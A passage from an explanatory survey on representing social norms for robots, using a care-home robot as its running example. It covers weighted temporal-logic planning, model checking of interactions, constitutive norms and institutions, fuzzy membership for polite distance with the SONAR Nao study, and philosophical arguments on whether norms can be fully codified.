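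4. The program combines the MDP with all the automata into a larger MDP, whose states record both the situation and the status of every norm.
5. The violation cost of a sequence is the sum, over all time steps t, of γᵗ times the weights of the norms suspended at t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later violations count for less and the total stays finite.
6. The program looks for parts of the larger MDP where the robot can remain forever while satisfying every automaton. It then calculates the policy with the lowest expected violation cost for getting there and staying there.
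7. After each real step, the robot goes back over its history and finds the cheapest explanation of which norms it suspended and when. This lets it recover when an action turns out badly by chance.

A separate program can pursue the robot's other goals, but the norms take priority over them. This is an advantage over the penalties in HATP, where a large enough penalty for delay could outweigh a social rule.

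The demonstration used a simulated vacuum cleaner in two rooms, with a person who wandered between them. It had norms to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), prevent injury to humans (40,000) and not talk while a person is speaking (5). The discount factor was 0.99. With only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuumed until its battery ran low and then suspended the norm while it recharged. Three other scenarios involved conflicts:

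| Situation | Violation costs | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Wait |
| There is broken glass, and the robot cannot warn the person | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuum |
| There is broken glass, and the person is on the phone | Interrupt with a warning and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupt |

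The last of these choices depends on the discount factor, although all of them look sensible. The interruption adds only 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 to the total penalty, because the robot needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8. The other 100, which is 1/(1 − 0.99), is the penalty for never cleaning up the glass. Raising the discount factor to 0.996, a small change to a setting that nobody would recognise as a norm, would increase that part to 250. Vacuuming would then have the lower total penalty, so the robot would damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

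The paper also acknowledges that the time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of norms, partly because the robot chooses whether to keep or suspend each one at every step. Most of the computation happens before the robot starts, which helps with live interaction, but it requires every transition probability in advance, and these are hard to obtain for residents' behavior.

Malle and colleagues cite the method as an example of how a robot could resolve norm conflicts. Kasenberg and Scheutz have also worked on inferring LTL formulas from behaviour. Wider use with people still seems to be at an early stage. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes human-robot interaction as an area where generating behaviour from formal specifications "could have particularly strong impact". Some of the planners it covers treat a person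 as a source of uncertainty, and others treat a person as a collaborator or an adversary.

### A sound behind the door

The vacuum cleaner always knows what state it is in. A care-home robot may hear a muffled sound from room 12 and not know whether it is a call for help or the television. Let p be the probability that it is a call. Suppose that entering wrongly costs 2, failing to help costs 10, and the right decision costs nothing. The expected costs are:

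- Enter: 2 × (1 − p)
- Wait: 10 × p

Entering is better when 2(1 − p) < 10p, which means p > 1/6. The robot should go in even if the sound is probably the television.

The robot could also ask "Did you call?" through the door. Suppose it always learns from the answer whether the resident needs help, and the delay carries a penalty of 1 if they do. Asking then has an expected penalty of p, which makes it better than waiting for any p above zero and better than entering for any p below 2/3. But a resident who has fainted cannot answer, so the robot also needs a rule for what to do when it hears no reply.

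The threshold of 1/6 depends only on how bad one violation is relative to the other. Malle and colleagues suggest estimating a norm's demand from how consistently people follow it, how forcefully they insist on it and how severely they punish violations. They also propose a scale from 0 for prohibited to 1 for prescribed. This evidence can show that people rank "required" above "suggested", but planning requires a measure of how many times worse one violation is than another. Asking the staff about cases would be more direct. If they would go in once they thought there was a one-in-six chance of a call, they consider failing to help five times as bad as entering wrongly.

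Adding up penalties suits norms that people are willing to trade against each other, such as punctuality and quiet, but it suits strict norms less well. Under the vacuum cleaner's weights, a one-in-500 chance of injuring someone carries a penalty of 80, while leaving a room dirty forever carries a penalty of 100. The robot would therefore accept the risk of injury to keep the room clean, a trade many people would refuse.

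Kasenberg and Scheutz mention lexicographic ordering as an alternative for future work. A planner would compare options by the most important norm first and use weaker norms only to break ties. No amount of dirt could then justify an injury. But if N4 came first, the robot would enter the bedroom whenever a sound had any chance of being a call, even if it was probably just a creak. Very large weights have almost the same effect. With weights of 40,000 for failing to help and 5 for intruding, the robot would enter at a probability of about one in 8,000. A reasonable compromise is to treat N4 as strict only above a minimum probability that the staff have agreed on. Someone still has to choose that number, but a care-home manager can understand it and argue about it.

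### Checking an interaction before it runs

Designers can prevent some breaches before a robot meets anyone. A model checker explores every state that a design can reach and determines whether any path violates a given formula. Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2018), in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, built a design tool called RoVer around this technique. The designer assembles an interaction from small units, such as greeting someone, asking a question or handing over an object. Units can run one after another or at the same time, and the result of one can determine which comes next. RoVer translates the whole design into a network of states and checks it against norms in LTL, including these:

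- The robot does not speak while the person is speaking: G(humanSpeaking → ¬robotSpeaking).
- The robot says goodbye: F Farewell.

In one example, an early design for a delivery robot has it greet the person, check their identity and hand over a package. RoVer reports that the interaction can end without a farewell, for instance if the identity check fails. The designer adds a farewell and, alongside it, a unit that waits for the person to respond. That unit prompts the person to speak, so the robot might now say goodbye while the person is replying. Turning off the prompt fixes the problem. Such faults are easy to miss because each unit is harmless by itself.

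Nine students with some programming experience tested RoVer by designing an information robot for the entrance of a university building. After finishing a first design, five received the model checker's feedback and four looked for errors by hand. The students with feedback judged the number of errors in their designs more accurately, with an average discrepancy of 0.13 against 0.31 after adjustment for complexity. They also found errors easier to locate and understand. They did not work significantly faster or produce significantly better designs, and they rated the effort involved higher on average (3.70 against 2.75).

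This is weak evidence that the tool improves robots. The groups were tiny, and it is unsurprising that the group with a program that reports errors was better at counting them. Finding no improvement in designs among nine people also does not show that the tool has no benefit.

RoVer raises false alarms because it considers every possible event, however unlikely. Its users also could not add their own norms. In *Transforming Robot Programs Based on Social Context*, Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2020) instead have people score their own paths through an interaction, and a program uses the scores to change the interaction's structure. Designs need this kind of adaptation because an escort robot that behaves well in an airport may be unsuitable for a library.

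A correct design is useful only if the robot's software matches it. The tools that Calinescu and colleagues describe can turn a verified model into code automatically, which removes one source of error. The checker's results still depend on the designer's assumptions about people, such as RoVer's assumption that nobody will keep the robot waiting forever.

More recent systems let people without training in logic supply the rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to plans written by a large language model (LLM). In one example, a counsellor must escort three relatives to a room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. The system extracts these rules from the counsellor's request, translates them into formal language, and then translates them back into English so the counsellor can confirm them. The user sets how strict each rule is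 with a slider. A model checker tests the LLM's plan and reports violations to both the user and the LLM, which tries again. In a study with 12 people, the system improved the perceived quality of the plans and users' satisfaction, and control over strictness made planning more flexible. Participants planned on a computer, so the study does not show how well the method would work with a robot in conversation.

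The confirmation step matters because a model checker can only test the formula it receives. If the LLM has mistranslated "knock before you go in", even a perfect check will approve the wrong behaviour. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot system in which an LLM also writes the LTL. A program without an LLM then replaces each logical symbol with a fixed English phrase, so the user reads a direct rendering of the stored formula. If the user finds a mistake, the LLM uses the correction to write a new formula.

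## Roles, vague words and degrees: connecting norms to what a robot senses

N2 depends on whether somebody has invited the care-home robot in, but no sensor on the robot detects an invitation directly. The camera supplies pixels and the microphone supplies sound levels. Engineers call the link between a symbol such as "invited" and the robot's sensor readings or motor commands the symbol's grounding. A norm can be logically correct and still produce bad behaviour if its symbols are grounded wrongly.

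### An open door as an invitation

N1 to N5 tell the robot what to do. A constitutive norm instead establishes what counts as what. Tomic and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Searle, whose formula is "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as money in trade, and putting a paper in a box counts as voting in an election. In the care home, an open bedroom door (X) might count as an invitation (Y) during the day (C). An answer-set program could include these lines:

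```
invited :- door_open, daytime, not do_not_disturb_sign.
invited :- says_come_in.
```

The robot cannot break either line, because neither requires any action. It breaks N2 if it goes through an open door at midnight. But the lines determine what N2 requires in practice. If the residents agree that open doors are only for fresh air, a technician deletes the first line, and the robot has to wait for a spoken invitation even though nobody has edited N2.

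If a home adopts the convention that an open door counts as an invitation, a resident who leaves her door open has invited visitors in, even if she only forgot to close it. In the same way, a ballot paper in the box counts as a vote even if the voter ticked the wrong name. Without the convention, an open door might still be evidence that the resident would like company, and the robot could estimate how likely that is. The convention reduces this guesswork, but residents will occasionally get unwanted visits.

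Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *WSM-Aware HRI* that a robot entering a room marked "Do Not Disturb" may navigate successfully and still violate people's expectations of privacy. In their example, the robot tells the user about the sign. They treat such constraints as part of the state of the world, alongside facts such as whether the lights are on. They support this approach only with qualitative examples, but it is sensible because a planner that already tracks lights can track signs in the same way.

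A robot may also have to infer the context. In *Too Cool for School*, an earlier paper by Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, a hospital robot has to tell a boy called Tom that lessons have begun. If his roommate is asleep, the planner infers that the social context is "Silent", so the robot beeps and shows the message on its screen. Otherwise it tells him aloud. The planner chose correctly in both trials, but the experimenter entered the sensor values on a keyboard. The trials therefore show that a plan can change with the context, but they did not test whether the robot can recognise a sleeping child.

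### One institution in two places

The framework that Tomic and colleagues published in 2018 gathers the norms of a social situation into an institution, which has four parts:

- **Roles**, such as buyer and seller.
- **Actions**, such as paying.
- **Artifacts**, which are kinds of object, such as goods.
- **Norms** that connect them.

A norm consists of a qualifier and one or more triples, each made up of a role, an action, and an artifact or second role. For example, must((buyer, pay, seller)) is an obligation, and before((customer, pays, money), (waiter, serves, food)) fixes an order. Another kind of norm limits how many agents may have a role, such as one goalkeeper in a football team.

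The domain describes the particular robots and rooms separately. It lists the agents, the physical objects, the behaviours, and which agent can perform which behaviour with which object. It also has state variables, such as where an agent is and whether a behaviour is active. The grounding then maps agents to roles, behaviours to actions and objects to artifacts. Children playing football in a meadow might ground the goalposts in two trees. Robots at the RoboCup tournament can use the same institution with a different grounding.

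A program can first check whether the grounding is admissible, meaning that every agent can do what its role requires and each role has the right number of agents. It can then check whether a trajectory, a record of the state variables over time, satisfies every norm. Each qualifier corresponds to a set of permitted trajectories. For "must", these are the trajectories in which every agent with the role performs a matching behaviour at least once.

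Tomic and colleagues work through a trade in which a Nao, a small humanoid robot, buys a battery from a woman called Sally. The behaviour "give" realises both paying and handing over goods, and "take" realises both kinds of receiving. The program has to compare two stories:

| Moment | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Nao offers cash | Nao offers cash |
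| 3 | Sally takes the cash | Sally takes the cash |
| 4 | Sally gives Nao the battery | Sally gives Nao the cash back |

Both stories satisfy all four "must" norms, because the definition of "must" does not depend on the object. In story B, Sally has given something and Nao has taken something. A separate norm, use((seller, giveGoods, goods)), requires the object to count as goods under the grounding. Cash does not count as goods, so story B is not a trade.

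They also tried the framework on real robots with a children's game. A runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher chases the runner. One robot could move only by following floor tags towards a tag reader, so it could be the catcher but not the runner. A second robot was the runner at first, and then a child took over. The researchers changed the mapping from agents to roles but kept the norms the same.

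The same method could carry N1 from the care home to a hospital ward that has curtains instead of doors:

| Institution | Care home | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor (role) | The robot | The robot |
| Entrance (artifact) | The bedroom door | The curtain round a bed |
| Room (artifact) | The bedroom | The space inside the curtain |
| Knock (action) | Tap on the door | Ask "May I come in?" |
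| Enter (action) | Drive through the doorway | Drive past the curtain |

N1 becomes before((visitor, knock, entrance), (visitor, enter, room)), plus a "must" norm so that the robot knocks at all. But the published definition of "before" requires every performance of the first action to precede every performance of the second. A robot that visits room 12 and then knocks at room 14 would break the norm, because its second knock comes after its first entry. Tomic and colleagues offer their definitions as illustrations, and an engineer could write a narrower one or check each visit separately. Still, a norm that looks portable can contain a semantic mistake that a care-home manager is unlikely to find.

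Roles offer another way to handle a call for help. N2 could apply to visitors and N4 to helpers, with a constitutive norm that makes the robot a helper when a resident calls. The two norms would then never apply to the robot at the same time, and N2 would not need to mention the emergency. This moves the decision into the assignment of roles but does not make it easier, since the robot still has to tell a call from the sound of the television.

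The framework gives each agent only one role and leaves overlapping institutions to future work, so a separate mechanism would have to switch the robot from visiting to helping. In *An Institutional Robotics Approach to the Design of Socially Aware Multi-Robot Behaviors*, Wasik, Martinoli and Lima describe such a mechanism for teams of robots that guide people or block a passage. The robots recognise a social situation and activate the matching institution, and a graph prevents conflicting institutions from running together. Wasik and colleagues call this recognition "grounding", but Tomic uses the word differently. They tested the mechanism in a simulator.

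A shared vocabulary would make it easier to move norms between robots. The standard IEEE 7007-2021 (IEEE, 2021) is a set of ontologies (formal vocabularies of concepts, definitions and axioms) for ethically driven robots. It covers norms and ethical principles, among other areas, according to IEEE RAS's *RAS Standard Receives IEEE SA Emerging Technology Award*. It does not address any particular application, so a care home that used it would still need to connect the standard's terms to what its robots sense.

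### Three numbers for one distance

N5 requires a polite distance, and no fact about the building settles where politeness begins. Fuzzy logic deals with such words by letting a measurement fit them to a degree. A membership function assigns each measurement a number from 0 (does not fit at all) to 1 (fits fully). A common shape is the trapezoid, which rises from 0 at s₁ to 1 at c₁, stays there until c₂, and falls back to 0 at s₂. On the rising side, the degree for a measurement x is

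μ(x) = (x − s₁) / (c₁ − s₁)

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, a paper about a control system for norm-aware robots, simulate a society in which a medium distance averages 0.92 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3. They chose the values for the simulation, so these are not findings about real people. In their scheme the flat top of the trapezoid is centred on the average and as wide as the standard deviation, so it runs from 0.77 to 1.07 metres. Suppose that the slopes reach zero two standard deviations from the average, at 0.32 and 1.52 metres, and that "polite" in N5 means "medium". A robot 0.63 metres from a resident then keeps a polite distance to the degree

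(0.63 − 0.32) / (0.77 − 0.32) = 0.69

The robot would have to back up 14 centimetres to comply fully. In the paper's other simulated society, where a medium distance averages one metre, the same position fits only to degree 0.51.

This 0.69 is a degree of fit, not a probability. Even if the robot knew its distance to the millimetre, "medium" would still fit imperfectly. Degrees of fit also need not add up to 1. With a trapezoid built in the same way for "low", which averages 0.46 metres, the robot's distance is low to degree 0.58 as well as medium to degree 0.69.

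The sensor introduces uncertainty, which is separate from vagueness. If the range finder is accurate to within 3 centimetres, the true distance is between 0.60 and 0.66 metres, and the degree of fit is between 0.62 and 0.76. A better sensor would narrow that range but would not make the word "polite" less vague. How strongly residents insist on N5 is another separate matter, which cannot be determined from sensor readings or the definition of "polite".

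| Number | Invented example for N5 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy membership | 0.69: the distance fits "polite" fairly well | A different meaning of "polite" |
| Probability | 0.95: the reading is probably accurate to within 3 cm | A better sensor |
| Normative demand | 0.7: residents insist on the norm mildly | A change in residents' attitudes |

Multiplying the three numbers into one score can hide differences that affect what the robot should do. Here the product is 0.46. It would also be 0.46 if the robot heard a sound with a 0.46 probability of being a call for help, since the meaning of the call is clear and the demand is as strong as it can be. In the first case the robot should perhaps move back a little, but in the second it should go in at once. Keeping the numbers separate also helps with repairs, because when residents complain, a technician needs to know whether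 to replace the range finder, adjust the meaning of "polite" or ask how much the norm matters.

### Can one scale hold every kind of norm?

Malle and colleagues propose a scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), on which a permission has the value 0.5. "Frowned upon" would be somewhat below 0.5 and "suggested" somewhat above it.

The scale can represent negation. If entering has the value 0.1, staying out can have the value 0.9, just as F(enter) is equivalent to O(¬enter). The distance from 0.5 can represent a norm's strength, which a planner could use to set the penalty for violating the norm.

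Permissions fit this scale less well. Malle and colleagues found that people also rank English terms for permission by degree, but the scale puts every permission at or near the midpoint. An act that nobody has considered would presumably be there too, so the scale, like standard deontic logic, does not distinguish explicitly permitted acts from acts that nobody has ruled on.

Averaging causes more trouble when people disagree. Suppose half the night staff insist that the robot must knock, and the other half insist that it must not, because knocking wakes people. The average is 0.5, which wrongly implies that the robot may do either. Similarly, N2 puts entering near 0, and N4 puts it at 1 when a resident calls. A program has to store these as two norms, because a single value for entering would hide the conflict.

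Malle and colleagues also describe a proposal to represent prevalence as a confidence interval around the demand value. A wide interval would at least distinguish the divided night staff from indifferent ones. But the width of a confidence interval also depends on the number of people surveyed. If ratings of N1 average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, surveying 25 people gives a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.98, and surveying 400 gives about 0.88 to 0.92, even though the norm is equally common in both cases. For a dying norm that people still insist on, the interval could be narrow even though prevalence is low.

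Elsewhere in the same paper, Malle and colleagues give a better definition of prevalence, as an estimate of the proportion of people who obey the norm. A designer supplies a starting value, and the robot updates it by watching people and asking them. One scale can represent prescriptions and prohibitions of different strengths, but a robot should store the type of norm, its prevalence and the amount of evidence in separate fields.

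### Fuzzy rules in a working robot

Fuzzy logic entered this field partly through work on culture. In *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues (2017) objected that designers often build their own culture into a robot without stating it. Their method, developed in connection with CARESSES, a European and Japanese project on culturally competent assistive robots, describes cultural factors in words such as "low" and "high" and uses fuzzy rules to map them to settings of the robot's behaviour. *Fuzzy logic for culture-aware robotics*, published by the same group that year, adapts the robot's conversational distance to individualism, one of the dimensions on which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared cultures.

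This makes a cultural assumption visible and easy to change, which suits N5, but a cultural score is only a starting point because a resident may stand closer or further away than most people from her country do. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) continues the work on fuzzy norms and draws on the literature about SLEEC rules.

SONAR combines fuzzy rules with explicit obligations. It follows the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program stores information about the world (beliefs), goals (desires) and the plans it has begun (intentions). In the version that Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested, one component collects the latest sensor data every 0.2 seconds and prepares beliefs for the main program. Three types of rule then apply:

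- **Interpretation rules** give readings a social meaning. If the distance is low, the situation is very likely personal, and if it is medium, the situation is very likely social.
- **Qualification rules** set the manner of an action. In a personal situation the robot speaks quietly, and in a social one at medium volume.
- **Obligations and prohibitions** have the form ⟨s, z, t⟩, where s is a condition, z is "oblig" or "prohib", and t is a goal or an action.

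One obligation is ⟨social_distance ∧ socially_related_situation ∧ not_greeted(person), oblig, greet(person)⟩. A related prohibition keeps the robot from starting a topic before greeting the person. Obligations create goals, so the robot greets people without prompting, whereas the calculus of Olson and colleagues only permits it to greet them.

The fuzzy rules are most useful where behaviour can vary smoothly. In the earlier example, the robot is 0.63 metres from the resident, and the simulation's average volumes are 30 decibels for "low" and 60 for "medium". Weighting each volume by its degree of fit, a simplification of SONAR's calculation, gives about 46 decibels. If the resident leans 3 centimetres closer, the volume falls to 44. A system that used only the best-fitting word would drop from 60 decibels to 30, because "low" fits better than "medium" at 0.60 metres.

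Obligations cannot vary by degree, since the robot either greets someone or does not. A program has to turn the degree into a yes or no, and a small sensor error near the boundary can change the answer. This hardly matters for greetings, but for N2 a designer would do better to have the robot ask for clarification near the boundary than to let a 3-centimetre difference determine the answer.

The tuples can express N2 as ⟨¬invited, prohib, enter⟩ and N4 as ⟨calls_for_help, oblig, enter⟩, but they have no field for demand. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad avoided conflicts by choosing compatible rules for their experiment, and they set priorities among the robot's activities by hand.

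### Twenty-five people and a captain's hat

In December 2022, 25 volunteers at Delft University of Technology, most of them doctoral students or researchers, each talked to a Nao robot under two control programs, SONAR and Nao-Chatbot, in random order. Nao-Chatbot used the same language model as SONAR but had the social rules switched off and only replied to what people said. The volunteers had to greet the robot, put on a captain's hat and play the captain, tell it a secret, show interest in an object, and say goodbye.

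The success rate is the share of the 25 conversations in which SONAR behaved as intended. Accuracy also counts correct actions at the wrong moment as errors.

| Task | Accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 96% | 96% |
| Adapting to the captain | 69% | 100% |
| Responding to a secret | 68% | 72% |
| Noticing interest in an object | 26% | 52% |
| Goodbye | 57% | 64% |
| Average | 63% | 77% |

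The result for secrets looks worse than it was because five people never told one. The robot responded properly to 18 of the other 20. The result for objects is poor, since the robot started talking about an object at the wrong moment 26 times and at the right moment 13 times.

The captain task shows how a correct norm can fail when it is poorly connected to what the robot senses. The robot had to treat a captain with respect by saluting, speaking formally and calling the person "Sir". It did so in every conversation, but it also did so 11 times when it shouldn't have. The program inferred that it was talking to a captain whenever the camera detected the hat, even if the hat was still on the table. The mistake was in the constitutive rule linking the hat to the role of captain, which should have required somebody to be wearing the hat. The norm itself and the camera's identification of the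 hat were both correct. A care-home robot could make the same mistake by taking an open wardrobe for an open bedroom door.

The single failed greeting had a different cause. The vision software did not detect the person and the distance at the same time, so the condition for greeting never became true. A better camera would fix this, whereas the hat problem needs a better rule.

In 2019, Malle and colleagues anticipated the difficulty with the hat. They suggested that individual features of a scene might activate norms directly, but warned that contexts often depend on relations, such as who is doing what and where, which machines of the time could not recognise well. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, could help locate such faults. It gives an agent a first-person image, an ordinary goal and an unstated norm, such as keeping out of private rooms. Researchers can then repeat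 the task with a hint about the general category of norm, or with the rule itself. If an agent still fails when given the rule, the cause is not ignorance of the norm. However, the objects in the images are already marked and numbered, which removes some of the perceptual work that a robot in a corridor would have to do.

SONAR took 1.87 seconds on average to respond, against 1.53 for the chatbot, and none of the participants mentioned the difference. Some of SONAR's delays were much longer, and its response times had a standard deviation of 3.29 seconds, against 0.61 for the chatbot. The delays occurred mainly at the end of the interaction, and some participants left the room before the robot had said goodbye. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad could not find the cause. In a care home, occasional stalls would be acceptable for small talk but not for N4, even if the robot usually responded within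 two seconds.

In questionnaires, people rated SONAR as more sociable, considerate and proactive than the chatbot, and they enjoyed the conversation more. The largest difference was in whether the robot had behaved appropriately, with an effect size of 0.46, medium by the paper's classification. SONAR did significantly better on 21 of 65 questions. Chance alone would produce about three such results at the 5% level, so most of these differences are probably real. However, the tests were one-sided, so they could not show whether the chatbot did better on any question. The abstract also reports higher perceived trust, but the detailed results show no significant difference. The closest finding is that people were more willing to follow the robot's advice.

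The cause of the better ratings is less clear, because the chatbot lacked the proactive behaviour as well as the norms. It did not ask questions of its own or start talking about things in the room. Of the 23 people who noticed a difference between the robots, eight described the chatbot as more passive. The two factors overlap, because one of SONAR's norms is to take an active part in conversation. Still, a proactive robot without rules about greetings, roles or secrets might have scored nearly as well. The study also does not test whether explicit representation matters, because participants rated the robot's conduct and could not see its rules. A robot with the same conduct hard-coded would presumably have received the same ratings.

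### Learning what "medium" means

SONAR can also adjust its membership functions to the people around it. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad left this feature out of the study with volunteers, because it needs more data than one conversation provides. It changes the meaning of words such as "medium" but leaves the rules as they are. (Learning new norms is a separate problem.) For each social interpretation, the program works as follows:

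1. It collects measurements until it has a set number, such as 10 or 40.
2. It finds the fuzzy rules that mention this interpretation, such as "if the situation is social, keep a medium distance".
3. It stretches the scale if necessary, so that the scale covers all the observed values.
4. It moves the flat top of the trapezoid towards the average of the measurements.
5. It widens or narrows the flat top to bring it closer to their standard deviation.

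The simulation covered two invented societies in 40 runs of 1,000 observed interactions each. In half the runs, the robot always knew what kind of situation it was observing. In the other half, it had a 20% chance of misidentifying each one. Over the last 200 interactions, the average error in the centres of the functions was between 0.30 and 0.36 on the paper's scale, compared with 6 to 15 over the whole run. Misidentifying situations made almost no difference to the centres. The first adjustment came after 73 interactions when the program needed 10 measurements per situation, and after 313 when it needed 40.

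The widths had larger average errors than the centres and, oddly, these errors were smaller when a fifth of the labels were wrong. This suggests that the estimated width does not track data quality very well.

The simulation also avoids a problem that a real robot would face, because its wrong labels were random. A real robot's would depend partly on distance, which the Nao study used as one cue for deciding whether a situation was personal, social or public. Suppose a robot starts with a "medium" distance that is too short and classes friendly conversations at 1.5 metres as public. It then leaves those conversations out of its data about social distance, so its "medium" stays too short. To correct this, the robot needs another cue, such as what people are talking about, or a person who points out the mistake.

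Even perfect learning from measured distances would only capture what people do. If hurried staff habitually lean over residents in their chairs, the robot will learn to classify that distance as medium, and N5 will permit it, even if the residents wanted more room all along. To find out what people demand, the robot has to ask them or notice them drawing back.

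## Whether social norms can be written down in full

Since the first draft of the care-home norms, N2 has gained an exception for emergencies and a rule about open doors, and N5 has gained a distance in metres. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such additions will never end. A full encoding is also difficult because norms depend on what people expect of one another. It therefore has to describe people's beliefs, and programs reason slowly in the logics that can do so.

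### The argument against codification

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Which action is socially right depends on features of the situation, and no finite list contains every feature that could matter.
2. Any finite set of rules names only finitely many features.
3. So for any finite set of rules, there is a situation in which following them is socially wrong.

Suppose the robot's rules mention only invitations, calls for help and the time of day. If another feature can change which action is right, two situations can match in all the listed respects and still require different actions. The rules give the same instruction in both, so they are wrong in at least one. For example, if the robot brings tea to room 12 at three o'clock on two afternoons, N1 requires a knock both times, even if the resident has just fallen asleep after a night of pain on the second.

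The argument that social norms cannot be written down in full depends on the claim that no finite list can include every feature that matters. Having infinitely many possible situations is not enough, since a short rule such as "add 2" covers infinitely many cases. The argument also applies only to rules that a machine can follow without judgement. "Be considerate" is a finite rule that may never be wrong, but to follow it a robot would need to know what consideration requires in each case, which is what the other rules were meant to specify.

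### Do the relevant features run out?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave one reason to think social norms can't be written down in full. In a 1958 passage that Harvard's *Legal Theory* reproduces, he considers a rule against taking vehicles into a park. "Vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a penumbra of debatable cases such as roller skates. Hart calls this the open texture of rules in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* traces the term to a 1945 paper by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

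Hart traces the problem to two human limitations. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not chosen between quiet and the pleasure of children in electric toy cars. Similarly, if the robot reaches through a half-open door to put a tray on a shelf, the manager who wrote N2 may never have considered whether that counts as entering, or whether the norm is meant to protect residents from being disturbed or from being seen.

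Rules with open texture leave some cases unsettled. Hart adds that people who fix a word's meaning in advance will end up applying the rule to cases they would have wanted to exclude. A programmer has to take that risk, because the robot needs a definition of "enter" before it can run.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller went further and held that a rule's wording could never settle a case by itself, as Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban was meant for it. The sleeping resident poses the same kind of problem, because N1 clearly applies to her door and knocking is still wrong.

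McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, makes the claim about morality as a whole. However subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, and not necessarily because anyone has changed their mind. He offers little direct proof and mostly attacks the assumption that consistent behaviour must come from a principle that somebody could state. On his view, a kind person perceives what a situation requires. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a good reply, which is that people also just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules.

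Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, argues that a consideration can count for an action in one context and against it in another. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. This does not establish the first premise either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the way reasons vary with context could itself follow rules. In the short ASP program for N2 and N4, for example, the lack of an invitation forbids entry on ordinary days but has no effect in an emergency. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) develops a general theory of reasons from default logic and applies it to Dancy's argument.

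Some of Dancy's opponents argue that the relevant considerations must be finite, because otherwise nobody could reliably judge new situations. Their critics reply that even wise people may fail in completely new circumstances, and neither side has proved its position.

Computer scientists met a related problem when they tried to state what actions achieve. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the rule that people can cross a river by boat. The rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars, and a determined critic can always think of another exception. McCarthy's example is a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by cow dung dropped by a passing hawk. He calls this the qualification problem. It differs from the codification argument, which concerns whether an action is appropriate rather than whether it will work. Both problems apply to N1, since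 a knock achieves nothing if the television is too loud.

Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, say that programming "the vast network of human norms" in advance is impossible. Their reason is practical. Even if the network is finite, programmers could not write it all down or keep it up to date, so Malle and Scheutz want robots to learn the norms of the place where they work. The practical claim is weaker than the first premise and much easier to defend. Even the dressing robot, with its single task, needed more exceptions than rules. A complete list may be possible in principle, but that doesn't help an engineer if nobody can finish it before the robot starts work.

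### How far the replies work

One reply is that rules do not have to be complete to be useful. McCarthy wants to say that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, without listing everything that might. His method, circumscription, assumes that the only objects with a given property are those that the known facts require to have it. Applied to N1, it could work like this:

about_to_enter ∧ ¬abnormal → O(knock)

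The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless its facts imply otherwise. If a nurse reports that the resident of room 12 is asleep after a bad night, and a rule counts this as abnormal, the robot no longer has to knock. McCarthy acknowledges that such conclusions are conjectures. The robot always has an answer, but it may be wrong. Defaults therefore make the argument's conclusion less damaging, provided that somebody notices the mistakes and corrects the rules, but they do not refute it.

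Correction suits some norms much better than others. Suppose the robot visits 40 rooms a day and the staff find no mistake in 3,000 visits, which takes 75 days. By a standard statistical approximation, they can then be 95% confident that it makes a mistake in fewer than one visit in 1,000, as long as future visits resemble past ones. If residents call for help once a week, reaching the same confidence about N4 would take 58 years, and the first mistake might kill someone.

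Another reply is that a robot in one workplace meets few kinds of situation. McCarthy later made a similar distinction in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006), between "bounded informatic situations" and the general situation that common sense has to handle. Hart also thought that how much legislators can foresee varies by field. They can write a firm rule against killing because very few circumstances outweigh it, and those are easy to describe. For safety at work or care on the roads, they set a general standard and let officials or courts work out the details.

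By that test, N4 is easy to write in advance, because hardly anything outweighs a call for help. N5 is more like the duty to take reasonable care. Staff can specify N4 the most fully beforehand, which is useful because it is also the norm for which learning from mistakes is least acceptable.

The workplace reply is weaker for N1 and N2. A care home has few kinds of room, but any part of its residents' lives can come up there, including bereavements, quarrels, religious observances and love affairs. A designer could still write a few general rules that give a verdict on every situation the robot can distinguish, and these would be complete relative to the robot's vocabulary. But if the robot has no symbol for grief, it treats a grieving resident like any other, and no rule written in that vocabulary can correct the error.

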